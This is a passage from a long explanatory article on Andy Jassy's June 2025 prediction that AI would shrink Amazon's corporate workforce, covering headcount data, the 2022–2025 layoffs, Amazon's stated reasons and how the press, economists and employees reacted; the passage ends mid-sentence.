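# Andy Jassy's June 2025 prediction that AI would shrink Amazon's corporate workforce

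## What did Amazon's corporate workforce look like before the prediction?

On 17 June 2025 Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told employees that efficiency gains from AI would reduce its corporate workforce over the next few years. Amazon then announced two rounds of corporate layoffs, about 14,000 jobs in October 2025 and about 16,000 in January 2026. Together they were the largest workforce reduction in the company's history, according to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site. Many people saw the layoffs as the prediction coming true. Amazon's executives mostly gave other reasons, chiefly excess management layers and bureaucracy.

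Jassy's message was about generative AI, software that learns patterns from a very large body of examples and then produces text, computer code or images on request. It was also about AI agents, programs that use AI to carry out tasks for a user or another system. Amazon's layoffs and its complaints about bureaucracy began before the prediction, and in those earlier years Jassy explained them without mentioning AI.

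Jeff Bezos founded Amazon in 1994 as an online shop. The company now also runs physical stores, makes devices such as the Kindle and the Echo, sells advertising and streams films. Its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells computing power and storage to other organisations. Amazon reported net sales of $638 billion for 2024. Jassy joined in 1997, led AWS from 2006, and replaced Bezos as chief executive in July 2021; Bezos stayed on as executive chair. According to Fortune (2025), Jassy has pursued cost cuts aggressively since taking over. Beth Galetti is senior vice president of People Experience and Technology (PXT), Amazon's name for human resources.

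### Two headcounts

Amazon employs about one and a half million people, most of them in warehouses, according to the German broadcaster DW. The corporate workforce is the office staff: software engineers, product managers, recruiters, marketers, lawyers and the people who manage them. Jassy's prediction was only about the office staff, and Amazon publishes far less about them.

Amazon's total workforce nearly doubled between the end of 2019 and early 2025. Amazon (2020) reported 798,000 employees at the end of 2019, up from 647,500 a year earlier. As the pandemic sent shoppers online, the company hired more than 500,000 people in 2020, largely in warehouses and delivery, according to Dastin's September 2021 Reuters report, *Amazon CEO unveils 55,000 tech jobs in first hiring push*. Statista, a data company, puts the peak at 1.62 million in the first quarter of 2022. The number then fell somewhat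 and rose slowly again. In its results for the first quarter of 2025, the last before the prediction, Amazon reported 1,560,000 full-time and part-time employees, excluding contractors and temporary staff.

Dastin reported that Amazon put its corporate and technology staff at around 275,000 worldwide in September 2021, when Jassy announced plans to hire 55,000 more. Most coverage of the later layoffs puts the office staff at 350,000. *Amazon to cut thousands of more jobs than previously planned* (Spencer and Day, 2023) attributes that figure to an Amazon spokesperson, who gave it in November 2022 while the company was planning layoffs. If both figures count the same kinds of jobs, Amazon added about 75,000 office workers in fourteen months, an increase of more than a quarter.

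| Date | All employees | Corporate employees | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2019 | 798,000 | no figure | Amazon |
| End of 2020 | nearly 1.3 million | no figure | GeekWire |
| September 2021 | no figure | about 275,000 | Dastin |
| First quarter of 2022 | 1.62 million | no figure | Statista |
| November 2022 | no figure | about 350,000 | Spencer and Day |
| End of 2022 | 1.54 million | no figure | GeekWire |
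| End of 2023 | 1,525,000 | no figure | Amazon |
| End of 2024 | 1,556,000 | no figure | Amazon |
| First quarter of 2025 | 1,560,000 | no figure | Amazon |

Amazon's *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report it must file with the US securities regulator, gives a total of approximately 1,576,000 employees at the end of 2025 but does not split it between offices and warehouses. The quarterly results also give only a single employee figure. Amazon evidently can make the split, since it has published demographic data on corporate employees as a separate group since 2021. But when GeekWire looked for a current corporate headcount in January 2026, the latest public figure was still 350,000, which GeekWire dated to early 2023.

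Large US employers must report their staff to the government by job category. Amazon's *Employer Information Report* for October 2024 lists 1,192,263 people in the United States, including 87,658 executives and managers, 159,678 professionals, and 721,635 laborers and helpers. Managers and professionals together come to about 247,000, which is consistent with a worldwide office staff in the low or middle 300,000s but can't confirm it. This is because warehouses also have managers, some office workers are counted under administrative support or sales, and Amazon warns that the government's categories differ in many ways from its own.

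Nobody outside Amazon knows how many corporate employees it had in June 2025. The usual baseline for the prediction was already two and a half years old by then, and it predates most of the layoffs described below. Subtracting those layoffs gives about 323,000, but this assumes that Amazon hired nobody to offset them, and it did keep hiring. The workforce may also have shrunk through attrition, which means not replacing people who leave, and a company can do that without announcing it.

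### The layoffs of 2022 and 2023

Shoppers went back to their old habits as the pandemic eased, and Amazon's online sales growth slowed sharply. The company delayed warehouse openings and froze hiring, first in its retail group and then across its offices. In November 2022 Jassy told employees that Amazon was eliminating jobs in its devices and books businesses and had offered some human resources staff money to leave. He attributed the cuts to the difficult economy and several years of rapid hiring.

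The US Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires large employers to give advance notice of mass layoffs. These WARN notices often list job titles and locations. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Amazon begins mass layoffs among its corporate workforce* (2022) describes an early example from Amazon's first layoffs. In mid-November, Amazon told California authorities that it would lay off about 260 people, including data scientists and software engineers, effective 17 January. Such notices cover single states or sites, so they show which jobs Amazon cut in some places but not the full extent of its cuts worldwide.

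In November 2022, the press reported that Amazon planned to cut about 10,000 jobs. In January 2023, Jassy announced that the total would be just over 18,000, mostly in the stores business and human resources. He shared the news earlier than planned because an employee had leaked it. On 20 March, he announced about 9,000 more cuts, mostly in AWS, human resources, advertising and Twitch, the company's video streaming service. This brought the total to 27,000, nearly 8% of the 350,000 corporate employees.

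Jassy gave much the same reasons in each memo. In January he cited an uncertain economy, rapid hiring and the need for a stronger cost structure. In March he said that Amazon wanted to be leaner while still investing in what mattered most to customers, and mentioned limited hiring in a few strategic areas. He did not cite AI in any of the three memos. Some of the lost jobs were on projects that Amazon had closed or scaled back. Spencer and Day list a telehealth service, a delivery robot and a video-calling device for children.

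Other technology companies were also cutting staff. Fortune (2022) reported that Meta, the owner of Facebook, had just announced 11,000 layoffs, about 13% of its staff. It seems fairly clear that these companies were cutting jobs because they had hired for pandemic demand that did not last. Amazon acknowledged that it had taken on too many people, but *Amazon plans to lay off more than 10,000 workers* (Bove, 2022) reported that Jassy defended the expansion even as the layoffs began. In the March memo, he still maintained that the added headcount had made sense given the state of the business and the economy at the time.

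### The campaign against bureaucracy

By September 2024 Jassy no longer cited the economy, but he still cited Amazon's rapid hiring. In a memo of 16 September he wrote that the company had added a lot of managers as its teams grew, and with them more layers, the levels of management between the chief executive and the people who do the work.

Jassy said that with extra layers, more managers feel they have to review a proposal before it can move forward. He complained of "pre-meetings for the pre-meetings for the decision meetings". He also said that employees in charge of a project stop making recommendations because they expect someone higher up to decide anyway. He thought so much review was especially wasteful because Amazon can reverse most of its decisions if they turn out badly. Fortune (2024) also wrote that stories of endless deliberation over memos and of layers of approval had become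 commonplace at the company.

In the memo, Jassy told each division to raise its ratio of individual contributors (employees who manage nobody) to managers by at least 15% by the end of March 2025. He set up a "Bureaucracy Mailbox" where employees could send examples of unnecessary processes, and promised to read the emails himself. He also ordered office staff to work in the office five days a week from 2 January 2025, up from at least three.

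He also tied the office rule to culture. He wrote that when employees are together, they learn and practise Amazon's ways of working more easily and are better at inventing and teaching one another. Fortune (2025) reported that a main factor in the rule was his belief that new employees could not absorb the company's sixteen leadership principles without seeing colleagues apply them every day. Earlier in 2024 he had released an hour-long video explaining those principles. The rule allowed for sick children, travel and approved exceptions, but some employees still objected to it.

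The ratio target limits the number of managers relative to everyone else, so a division can meet it without dismissing anyone. For example, a division with 690 individual contributors and 115 managers has a ratio of six to one, and a 15% increase would raise that to 6.9 to one. The division could reach the target by dismissing 15 managers, by moving 14 managers into individual contributor jobs, or by keeping every manager and hiring 104 more individual contributors.

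Morgan Stanley analysts estimated that Amazon had 105,770 managers and, in the harsher case, could let as many as 13,834 of them go, according to Entrepreneur's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy Says the 'Way to Get Ahead' at Amazon*. That is a cut of about 13%, assuming every surplus manager leaves and nothing else changes. NBC Boston reported the estimate as up to 14,000 posts and cited organisational experts who thought the plan was about more than cutting costs and was an early sign that companies in general would have fewer layers of management.

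Jassy mentioned generative AI once in the September 2024 memo, in a list of newer investments that also included satellites and health care. He did not connect it with the number of managers or the size of the workforce. When Amazon's executives blamed layers of management and bureaucracy for the layoffs that followed the prediction, they were repeating an argument Jassy had made nine months before it. That counts against the suspicion that they invented the argument afterwards to hide AI's role, though they could still have used it because it was convenient.

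Entrepreneur reports that Amazon reached its target by combining teams and moving some managers down a level. The mass dismissal of managers did not happen in the months after the memo. The only round of layoffs Entrepreneur mentions from that period, in January 2025, affected dozens of people in communications and sustainability.

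## What exactly did Jassy predict in June 2025?

On 17 June 2025, Jassy sent employees a message that was almost entirely about generative AI, and Amazon published it on its website the same day. He had mentioned generative AI only once in his September 2024 memo on bureaucracy. Human resources told staff to read the June message, according to an employee quoted in a Washington Post report that Valley News (2025) reprinted.

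The prediction about jobs takes up three sentences near the end. Before that, Jassy described what Amazon was doing with AI and why he wanted it to do more.

### The case for more AI

Jassy began with Amazon's AI products. Alexa+, the new version of Amazon's voice assistant, could carry out tasks for customers as well as answer questions. Tens of millions of people were using an AI shopping assistant. Shoppers could photograph an object to find it for sale, or have an AI agent buy something from another company's website. Nearly half a million independent sellers were using AI to create product pages or get advice, and more than 50,000 advertisers had used Amazon's AI tools in the first quarter. For AWS customers, he listed chips that Amazon designs, services for building and running AI models, Amazon's Nova models and tools for writing code.

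He then said AI was helping Amazon decide where to stock goods, forecast demand and run its warehouse robots more efficiently. The company had also rebuilt its customer service chatbot with generative AI and was using the technology to improve product pages.

Few of these examples involve the office staff whose numbers he was about to predict. Most are things Amazon offers to customers, and the internal ones are largely about warehouses and customer service. He didn't name an office team that AI had made smaller or say how much labour it had saved, although he had given such a figure before. In 2024 he said that an AI coding assistant had saved Amazon's programmers 4,500 years of work on software upgrades, according to Valley News.

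Jassy thought Amazon was still near the beginning of its work with AI, and he gave three reasons for going faster. First, he expected AI agents to change how everyone works and lives by doing research, writing code, spotting anomalies in data, translating and automating many other tasks. He wrote that there would be billions of agents, though he acknowledged that many did not exist yet. Second, he expected agents to speed up invention at Amazon, because employees would do less rote work and start almost every task from a more advanced point. Third, he wanted Amazon to operate like "the world's largest start-up", by which he meant fast, inventive, lean and "scrappy".

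Jassy had already written about running Amazon like a start-up in his September 2024 memo on bureaucracy and his April 2025 letter to shareholders. In the June memo he connected the idea to AI, writing that he and the S-team, Amazon's senior leadership group, would keep taking steps to help the company move faster, have more ownership and invent more easily, and that AI would be "a substantial catalyst here". The word "catalyst" suggests that he saw AI as speeding up a change he already wanted for other reasons. Quartz's *AI means Amazon will need fewer white-collar workers over time, CEO says* describes the memo as a sharper version of the start-up idea, in which a company run that way might also have fewer people.

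Jassy said Amazon had "over 1,000" generative AI services and applications built or in progress, a small fraction of what it would eventually build. It is hard to learn much from that number because he did not separate finished systems from unfinished ones, or internal tools from products for customers. He promised new agents in every business unit and in "G&A areas", meaning general and administrative functions such as finance, human resources and legal work. He did not identify the office jobs at stake more specifically than that.

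### The passage on jobs

Jassy first wrote, cautiously, that generative AI and agents "should change the way our work is done". He then wrote more firmly that Amazon "will need fewer people doing some of the jobs" that exist today and more people doing other types of jobs. Up to this point he was predicting only a different mix of jobs. A company can need fewer translators and more robotics engineers while its total headcount stays the same.

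Jassy then wrote that it was "hard to know exactly where this nets out over time", but that Amazon expected AI to "reduce our total corporate workforce" in "the next few years". He predicted a fall in the medium run and left the long run open. The word "exactly" also suggests that he was less sure of the size of the change than of its direction.

Jassy used the word "expect", which makes this a forecast without a commitment to a target. Herrera and Cutter (2025) wrote in *Amazon CEO says AI will lead to smaller workforce* that Amazon "plans to reduce its workforce", which is stronger than what Jassy wrote. Still, Jassy largely controls the outcome he was forecasting. A chief executive who expects a smaller workforce can approve fewer hires and more layoffs, so a reduction would not by itself show that he understood what AI would do.

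Jassy predicted that AI would shrink the workforce "as we get efficiency gains from using AI extensively across the company". Efficiency gains here mean that the same work takes less labour.

Jassy may have used "reduce" to mean that Amazon would have fewer office workers than in June 2025, or only fewer than it would have had without AI. Executives sometimes talk about AI in the second way. Williams-Sonoma's chief executive told investors that the retailer would use AI to offset headcount growth, according to *CEOs Look to AI to Replace Workers*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Del Rey (2025) pointed out in *Andy Jassy is the perfect Amazon CEO* that Jassy himself had put some of AI's benefits under "cost avoidance and productivity" in his April letter.

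Journalists took Jassy to mean an actual fall in Amazon's corporate workforce. GeekWire wrote that it would shrink, and Day and Soper (2025), in *Amazon's Jassy says AI will reduce company's corporate ranks*, wrote that he expected it to decline. That is also the more natural reading, since his sentence was about the net effect of job gains and losses. If he meant only that the workforce would be smaller than it would otherwise have been, he could be right even if Amazon's office staff grew, and outsiders could hardly ever check.

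### What Jassy left out

Jassy didn't say how much the workforce would shrink. A drop of a few hundred people would literally fulfill his prediction, though few readers can have thought he meant a drop that small.

He also gave no date beyond "the next few years". If that means three to five years, the period ends between mid-2028 and mid-2030, so a workforce no smaller at the end of 2026 would not prove him wrong.

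Jassy also did not say how many corporate employees Amazon had at the time, and the latest public figure, 350,000, was more than two years old. Several news reports cited the prediction alongside the company's total of about 1.5 million employees, who were mostly warehouse workers. That total had risen 3% in a year and could keep rising while the corporate workforce shrank.

Jassy also didn't say whether the workforce would shrink through layoffs or attrition, and press reports disagreed from the start. The Irish Times' *AI will mean fewer white collar jobs, Amazon boss warns* (2025), a Financial Times report, called the memo a warning that AI would lead to layoffs, though Jassy did not use the word "layoffs". People familiar with the matter told Herrera and Cutter that Amazon expected the reduction to come largely through attrition, and that it did not expect mass layoffs in the near future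 like those of 2022 and 2023, though some teams could see layoffs over time.

Just over four months later, Amazon announced the October round of layoffs. Herrera and Cutter's sources may have been wrong, or Amazon may have changed its plans. The sources may also have been right about how Amazon expected AI to shrink the workforce, with the October round having other causes.

Amazon could already shrink through attrition. Business Insider's *Amazon employees slam CEO Andy Jassy's memo about AI killing corporate jobs* mentions that the company was freezing its retail business's hiring budget that year. According to Valley News, one employee wrote in an internal message that layoffs and departures without replacement had become the norm.

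### The prediction as a sum

Jassy's claim about the total can be written as a simple sum:

**later headcount = present headcount − jobs AI makes unnecessary + new kinds of jobs + jobs from growth**

Jobs from growth are additional jobs of the kinds Amazon already has, which it adds because the business is getting bigger. Jassy predicted, in effect, that over the next few years AI would make more jobs unnecessary than the other two terms would add.

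Jassy could be right about AI and still wrong about the total number of corporate workers. Suppose a company has 350,000 office workers. AI makes 40,000 of their jobs unnecessary, and the company hires 15,000 people for new kinds of work. That is a net loss of 25,000 jobs, but the total would still rise if the business grew enough to add more than 25,000 others.

| Invented example | Fast growth | Slow growth |
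|---|---|---|
| Present headcount | 350,000 | 350,000 |
| Jobs AI makes unnecessary | −40,000 | −40,000 |
| New kinds of jobs | +15,000 | +15,000 |
| Jobs from growth | +35,000 | +10,000 |
| Later headcount | 360,000 | 335,000 |

AI removes more than a tenth of the original jobs in both columns, but the fast-growing company still ends with 10,000 more people than it started with. Something similar may have happened at IBM. Its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told The Wall Street Journal that AI agents had replaced hundreds of human resources workers while the company's total employment rose, according to *CEOs Look to AI to Replace Workers*.

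The number of jobs AI makes unnecessary also depends partly on how much work the company wants done. In internal messages that Business Insider saw, many employees argued that if AI raised productivity by 50%, Amazon could either produce the same with fewer people or keep everyone and produce more. With that gain, 60 people could do the work of 90, so the other 30 jobs would be unnecessary unless Amazon wanted more work done. The employees thought Jassy had chosen to produce the same with fewer people.

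The 4,500 years of programming work don't translate into 4,500 unnecessary jobs either. Programmers who spend less time on upgrades can write other software, and Amazon might have put off some of the upgrades without the assistant.

### How to tell whether the prediction came true

Jassy's wording raises two questions. The first is whether Amazon's total corporate workforce fell below its June 2025 level. Answering it requires a headcount from June 2025 and a later one that covers the same kinds of jobs. The number of layoffs is not enough.

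The other question is whether the workforce fell because AI made Amazon more efficient. This is a separate question because companies also cut jobs for reasons unrelated to AI. If the invented company dismissed 20,000 managers to remove layers of management and nothing else changed, its headcount would fall to 330,000. Jassy's headcount forecast would have come true, but not for the reason he gave.

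The cause is much harder to establish than the outcome, because it requires judging what Amazon would have done without AI. Daniel Zhao, an economist at the jobs site Glassdoor, described the same difficulty for the whole economy in Maruf (2025), *Amazon says it will reduce its workforce as AI replaces human employees*. He expected AI to have a large effect on work, but said the job market had slowed along with the economy, which made it hard to tell how much of the slowdown was due to AI.

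AI may also be only part of the cause of any fall in the corporate workforce, and Jassy did not say how large a part it would play. His prediction could count as correct if efficiency gains from AI contributed to the fall at all or, by a stricter standard, only if the workforce would not have shrunk without them.

Jassy predicted that jobs would go because AI saves labour, so his wording also excludes layoffs made to help pay for data centers, even though AI would in a sense be behind those too. Amazon had committed to investing about $100 billion that year, mostly in AI infrastructure, according to The Irish Times.

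### How the press and outside observers reacted

The Financial Times called the memo a "rare explicit warning" from a senior technology executive. Its report in The Irish Times contrasted Jassy with other technology bosses, who talked about efficiency and were reluctant to say publicly that AI would eliminate jobs. Jassy linked AI to job cuts before any had happened, whereas Microsoft maintained that AI was not behind its decision to cut 3% of its workforce in May. Those cuts disproportionately affected software engineers in Microsoft's home state, and its chief executive had said only weeks earlier that software was probably writing 20% to 30% of the code in some projects.

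Other companies had come close to saying the same. Day and Soper noted that the e-commerce company Shopify had told employees to explain why AI couldn't do a job before asking for new staff, and that the language app Duolingo planned to stop using contractors for work AI could handle. Several reports also cited a May warning from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment as high as 20% within one to five years. According to Maruf, critics objected that such warnings rest on little evidence and come from people who stand to profit from AI.

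That objection applies to Jassy too. Amazon sells AI services to other companies, which are more likely to buy them if they believe that AI saves labour. It had also invested in Anthropic. Chapman (2025), in *Amazon's Andy Jassy suggests employees go to AI trainings*, noted that Amazon had announced another $4 billion for Anthropic in November 2024.

Outsiders disagreed about whether new kinds of work would make up for the lost jobs. BBC's *Amazon boss says AI will replace jobs at tech giant* quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology, who doubted it and asked what new jobs AI would create if it could do all "mundane human intellectual labor". DeepLearning.AI's article was more optimistic, citing European Central Bank researchers who found that employment in occupations affected by AI had risen over nearly a decade. But much of that decade came before generative AI, and employment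 can rise across an occupation while falling at one company. The article discloses that Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, sits on Amazon's board.

Amazon did not explain why Jassy had made the prediction public. When CBS News was preparing *Amazon CEO says AI agents will soon reduce company's corporate workforce*, a spokesperson referred its reporters back to the memo. Investors hardly seemed to react, and the shares were down 0.4% late that afternoon.

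Del Rey, who covers Amazon for Fortune, considered several possible motives for the memo. He thought it likely that parts of the company were resisting AI and that Jassy wanted to push them. He supposed the memo might also be meant to signal to Wall Street that Amazon's heavy AI spending would eventually cut costs. The Financial Times likewise mentioned pressure from investors to show savings. Del Rey thought it less likely that Jassy was preparing "glossy AI cover" for layoffs that had little or nothing to do with AI, a practice critics call AI-washing. He was writing four months before the October layoffs, so he didn't know what reasons Amazon would give for them.

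### How employees reacted

Business Insider saw dozens of messages in three internal channels with thousands of members in total. Most of the messages it quotes are hostile, although employees who were angry about the memo were probably more likely to write about it. One employee wrote sarcastically that nothing was more motivating on a Tuesday than reading that AI would replace your job. Another thought that Jassy had defined success as a smaller corporate workforce and had forgotten about customers. Some warned that AI tools were unreliable and that depending on them would lead to bad decisions.

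Several employees saw the memo as more of the cost-cutting they already associated with Jassy. One described his vision as "do what we do today cheaper, and also AI will happen". Others asked why the cuts seemed aimed at ordinary staff when the S-team had grown under Jassy. Quartz's *Amazon faces worker backlash over CEO's AI remarks* also highlighted this complaint.

A few agreed with him. One wrote that Amazon's AI app could replace middle management and "no one would notice". Another said Jassy had at least "said the quiet part out loud".

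The memo gave employees other reasons to think Jassy wanted small teams for their own sake. He urged them to learn "how to get more done with scrappier teams" and recalled that when he joined Amazon in 1997, he worked on leaner teams that got a lot done quickly without anything like generative AI. AI might make it easier for Amazon to return to smaller teams, but his example shows he thought they worked well without it.

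### What Jassy added in June and July

Jassy returned to the subject in a CNBC interview broadcast on 30 June. The host, Jim Cramer, read out the sentence about fewer people in some jobs and more in others, and asked him to be more specific. Jassy listed tasks for AI agents: coding, research, analytics, detecting anomalies, adapting content for different languages and, over time, spreadsheets. He said that "there will be fewer people doing some of the jobs" that the technology automates, and that Amazon would hire more people in AI and robotics.

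This made the expected job losses and gains more concrete, but Jassy gave no numbers for either. In his answer, he also didn't repeat the memo's forecast that Amazon's total corporate workforce would shrink. Edwards (2025), in *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy says AI will probably mean fewer jobs*, combined the interview with the memo.

On Amazon's quarterly earnings call on 31 July, Jassy said that AI would "make all our teammates' jobs more enjoyable" by taking over rote work. He described coding agents that gave programmers a head start and tools that flagged anomalies in financial data. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Andy Jassy says Amazon has chosen to 'embrace' AI*, heard a different tone from June. But Jassy had already written in the June memo that agents would make jobs at Amazon "even more exciting and fun".

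Some of Amazon's software engineers were finding the opposite. In recent interviews with The New York Times, cited by CBS News, they said that managers were pushing them to use AI and meet higher output goals. They described their work as more routine, less thoughtful and much faster.

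## How did Amazon explain the October 2025 cuts, and how were they read?

Over four days in late October 2025, news of the layoffs leaked, Galetti announced them to employees, and Jassy gave investors his reasons. By the time Jassy spoke, much of the press had already linked the layoffs to his June prediction.

### The first reports

On Monday 27 October, Reuters reported in *Amazon targets as many as 30,000 corporate job cuts, sources say* (2025) that Amazon planned to cut as many as 30,000 corporate jobs, starting the next day. It cited three people familiar with the matter. A cut of that size would have removed nearly a tenth of the corporate workforce and exceeded the 27,000 jobs lost in 2022 and 2023. Reuters wrote that Amazon was reducing expenses and making up for hiring too many people during the pandemic. Bloomberg's *Amazon Plans to Cut Corporate Jobs Across Core Departments* (2025)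 named logistics, payments, video games and cloud computing among the departments affected.

Two of Reuters' sources also said the layoffs were so large partly because too few people had quit over the five-day office rule. In June, Herrera and Cutter's sources had said Amazon expected AI to shrink the workforce largely through attrition. If both sets of sources were right, Amazon made some of the October layoffs because fewer people had left than it expected.

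None of these reasons involves AI saving labor. Reuters did link the cuts to AI, recalling Jassy's June remarks and quoting Sky Canaves, an analyst at the research firm eMarketer. Canaves thought the cuts showed that Amazon was probably getting enough "AI-driven productivity gains" in its corporate teams to manage with far fewer people. She inferred these gains from the layoffs and offered no separate evidence. She also said that Amazon was under pressure to offset the cost of its AI infrastructure. That pressure could lead to job cuts even if AI saved no labor.

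### Galetti's message

Early on Tuesday 28 October, employees found an email from Galetti in their personal accounts. It told them they were "no longer required to perform work on Amazon's behalf", according to Reuters, and offered a video call with human resources. Galetti also wrote to the whole company, and Amazon published that message on its website.

Galetti announced "an overall reduction in our corporate workforce of approximately 14,000 roles", about 4% of the usually cited total of 350,000 corporate employees. That was less than half the number Reuters had reported the day before. Galetti neither confirmed nor denied the larger figure, but said Amazon expected to find more places to remove layers in 2026.

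The 14,000 seems to be a net figure, because Galetti wrote that the changes would include hiring in some areas and reductions in others. It also counts roles, and some of the people in them could stay at Amazon. Most affected employees would have 90 days to look for another job inside the company, and recruiters would give them priority.

Galetti spent most of the message on how Amazon organizes its staff. She began with Jassy's September 2024 memo on layers and bureaucracy. She wrote that employees had since worked to reduce layers and increase ownership, Amazon's term for responsibility for a piece of work and authority to make decisions about it. She said teams were already moving faster as a result, and called the layoffs "a continuation of this work" that would also shift resources toward the company's "biggest bets".

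Galetti mentioned AI near the end, where she expected some people to ask why Amazon was cutting jobs while doing well. She replied that the world was changing quickly and that AI was letting companies innovate much faster than before, so Amazon needed to be "organized more leanly, with fewer layers and more ownership", to keep moving quickly.

Galetti argued that AI makes speed more important and that removing layers makes Amazon faster. She did not write that AI could now do the work of the people who were leaving. In June, Jassy had predicted that AI would do such work and that the resulting efficiency gains would shrink the workforce.

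Writing about 2026, Galetti did refer to something Jassy had said "earlier this year". She wrote that Amazon expected to keep hiring in key areas while finding more places to remove layers, increase ownership and "realize efficiency gains". The last phrase resembles the one Jassy used in June. But Galetti applied it to future changes and did not mention AI in that sentence, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the October cuts were the start of the AI-driven reduction he had predicted.

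### What the press made of it, and Amazon's clarification

Many journalists reported that Amazon had blamed AI. CRN did so in its headline, *Amazon Confirms 14,000 Layoffs; Says ‘AI’ Innovation Reason For ‘Reducing Roles’*, and The Daily Beast used stronger language in *Amazon Axes Thousands of Jobs in AI Bloodbath*. In The Verge's *Amazon is cutting 14,000 corporate jobs*, Hart took Galetti's reference to Jassy to mean the June memo and "efficiency gains" to mean job cuts.

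Some reports went beyond what Galetti wrote. Computer Weekly's *Amazon links planned mass layoff to AI* said she had specified that Amazon's AI investments "prompted and enabled" the cuts, but she had not. Bensinger's *US Senator Sanders challenges Bezos, Amazon on automation’s job impacts* said the company's note tied the 14,000 cuts partly to efficiency gains from AI software. That merges her passage on AI with her separate sentence about 2026.

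Amazon spokesperson Kelly Nantel responded the same day, telling The Verge that "AI is not the reason behind the vast majority of reductions" and repeating that the layoffs continued the previous year's work on layers and ownership. According to Hart, Nantel gave no specifics. The Daily Beast received the same statement.

NBC News' *Tens of thousands of layoffs are being blamed on AI* contrasted the statement with Galetti's message, which NBC had understood to say that AI was a leading cause. A few hours after that message, a representative who would not be named played down AI's role and declined to comment on the apparent mismatch.

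Part of the mismatch came from NBC's reading, because Galetti had not said that AI was replacing people. But she had used AI to explain why Amazon needed fewer layers, and that explanation would apply to most of the cuts. Nantel's statement is consistent with that explanation only if "the reason" means AI taking over the work. "Vast majority" also allows for AI having eliminated some jobs. If it meant 90%, for example, AI could have been the reason for up to 1,400 of the cuts.

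### Why people connected the cuts with the prediction

Many reporters linked the cuts to Jassy's June prediction mainly by timing. Bloomberg's *Amazon to Cut 14,000 Jobs as Jassy Looks to Ease Bureaucracy* (2025) opened by noting that the layoffs came "just months after" his warning, and Selyukh (2025) quoted the prediction in a report for NPR. The connection was a natural one to make, but the sequence alone can't show why Amazon made the cuts. Retail Dive and Stocktwits' *Amazon Layoffs* looked further back, to Jassy's September 2024 memo.

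In the Fortune article *Everyone thinks AI is replacing factory workers*, Roytburg (2025) explained how AI might have made the jobs unnecessary. Generative AI is good at drafting memos, summarizing meetings and producing status reports, tasks that fill much of a middle manager's day. Roytburg read the cuts as a bet that software could take over much of what managers do, but conceded that it was unclear whether this was Amazon's reason. Roytburg also described all 14,000 people as middle managers, which Galetti had not said. *The Pulse*, a software industry newsletter from The Pragmatic Engineer, cited GeekWire's finding that a quarter of the 2,300 people laid off in Washington State were software engineers.

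Two economists quoted in BBC News' *The AI job cuts are here* (2025) thought Amazon was a likely place for AI to affect jobs early. Enrico Moretti of the University of California, Berkeley, said the largest technology companies were leading AI-related cuts partly because they make and use AI. Lawrence Schmidt of the MIT Sloan School of Management said Amazon's scale probably lets it automate jobs faster than most rivals. He thought it "not at all crazy" that Amazon might want to drop certain roles, or stop hiring for them, if it could automate them quickly. Both were describing what was plausible for a company like Amazon, and Moretti acknowledged that the layoffs might also have been a correction after pandemic hiring.

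Others thought AI mattered because of what it cost. *Amazon is pushing out thousands of workers into a job market* (Chapman, 2025), an Associated Press report, quoted Neil Saunders of the research firm GlobalData, who said Amazon was operating from a position of strength but had to protect its profits while investing heavily in logistics and AI. He called the layoffs in some ways "a tipping point away from human capital to technological infrastructure". Verdict argued that AI was the reason for the layoffs, "but not in the way many have assumed". It said Amazon needed to borrow to build data centers and was cutting staff to keep its finances healthy.

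If Saunders and Verdict were right, AI helped cause the October round without confirming Jassy's prediction, which was about AI saving labor.

### The skeptics

Martha Gimbel, who directs the Budget Lab at Yale University, told BBC News that executives' remarks during layoffs were "possibly the worst way" to determine AI's effect on jobs. She said anxiety about AI leads people to overreact to individual companies' announcements, when the causes are often specific to the company. She had so far seen nothing that looked different from the usual pattern of hiring and firing at that point in an economic cycle.

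Morgan Frank of the University of Pittsburgh had compared unemployment risk across occupations. He found that the probability of office and administrative support workers claiming unemployment jumped in early 2023, just after ChatGPT launched, but he saw no discernible change in the trend for computer and mathematical occupations. He doubted that AI fully explained the rougher job market for either group. His research bears only indirectly on Amazon's layoffs because it covered the period around ChatGPT's launch, and AI tools had improved a great deal by October 2025.

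Axios' *Amazon CEO says layoffs aren't about AI* (2025) noted that AI was not among the three leading reasons for layoffs recorded that year by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks job cuts. Federal government cuts came first, followed by economic conditions and closures. According to Roytburg, employers had announced 946,000 job cuts through September and explicitly attributed just over 17,000 of them, less than 2%, to AI. These figures make AI a poor default explanation for a layoff, but they are weaker evidence about Amazon, which had far more AI expertise than most employers.

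Economists also gave reasons to doubt companies that did cite AI. David Autor, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told NBC News that it is much easier for a company to credit AI than to admit that it is bloated or unprofitable. Ernie Tedeschi, a former White House economist, told Axios that companies were under pressure to show investors and boards that they were adopting AI.

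Their argument fits Amazon only partly. Galetti did mention AI in a message about layoffs, and Amazon sells AI. But when journalists concluded that AI was the cause, Amazon told them it mostly wasn't. A company using AI as an excuse would presumably have left that conclusion uncorrected, unless it had become more worried about angering employees and politicians than about impressing investors.

### Jassy's answer on the earnings call

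Jassy first spoke publicly about the layoffs on 30 October, during Amazon's quarterly call with investors. According to Amazon's *AMZN Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), Mark Mahaney, an analyst at the investment bank Evercore ISI, asked whether the efficiencies Amazon was getting from AI would let it keep headcount "relatively flattish for the foreseeable future".

The question came close to asking for an update on the June prediction, but Jassy explained only the recent layoffs and said nothing about how much labor AI was saving or where headcount was going. He said the layoffs were "not even really AI-driven, not right now, at least" and "not really financially driven", and attributed them to culture. The transcript has mistakes elsewhere, but this passage matches the one in CRN's *Amazon CEO Explains Layoffs, Buying ‘A Lot Of Nvidia,’ AI Chip Innovation* almost word for word.

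Jassy explained that Amazon had grown fast for several years, adding locations and types of business, and had ended up with many more people and "a lot more layers". He said extra layers can leave the employees "doing the actual work" with less ownership, sometimes without leaders noticing. He wanted these employees to make most of the "two-way door" decisions, Amazon's term for choices it can easily reverse. As he had in September 2024, Jassy complained that layers slow the company down and said he wanted fewer of them.

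GeekWire supplied a figure that supports the first step, citing a report by The Information that Amazon's corporate headcount tripled between 2017 and 2022. But growth by itself adds fewer layers than one might expect. In an idealized company where every manager supervises the same number of people, the number of management layers is roughly

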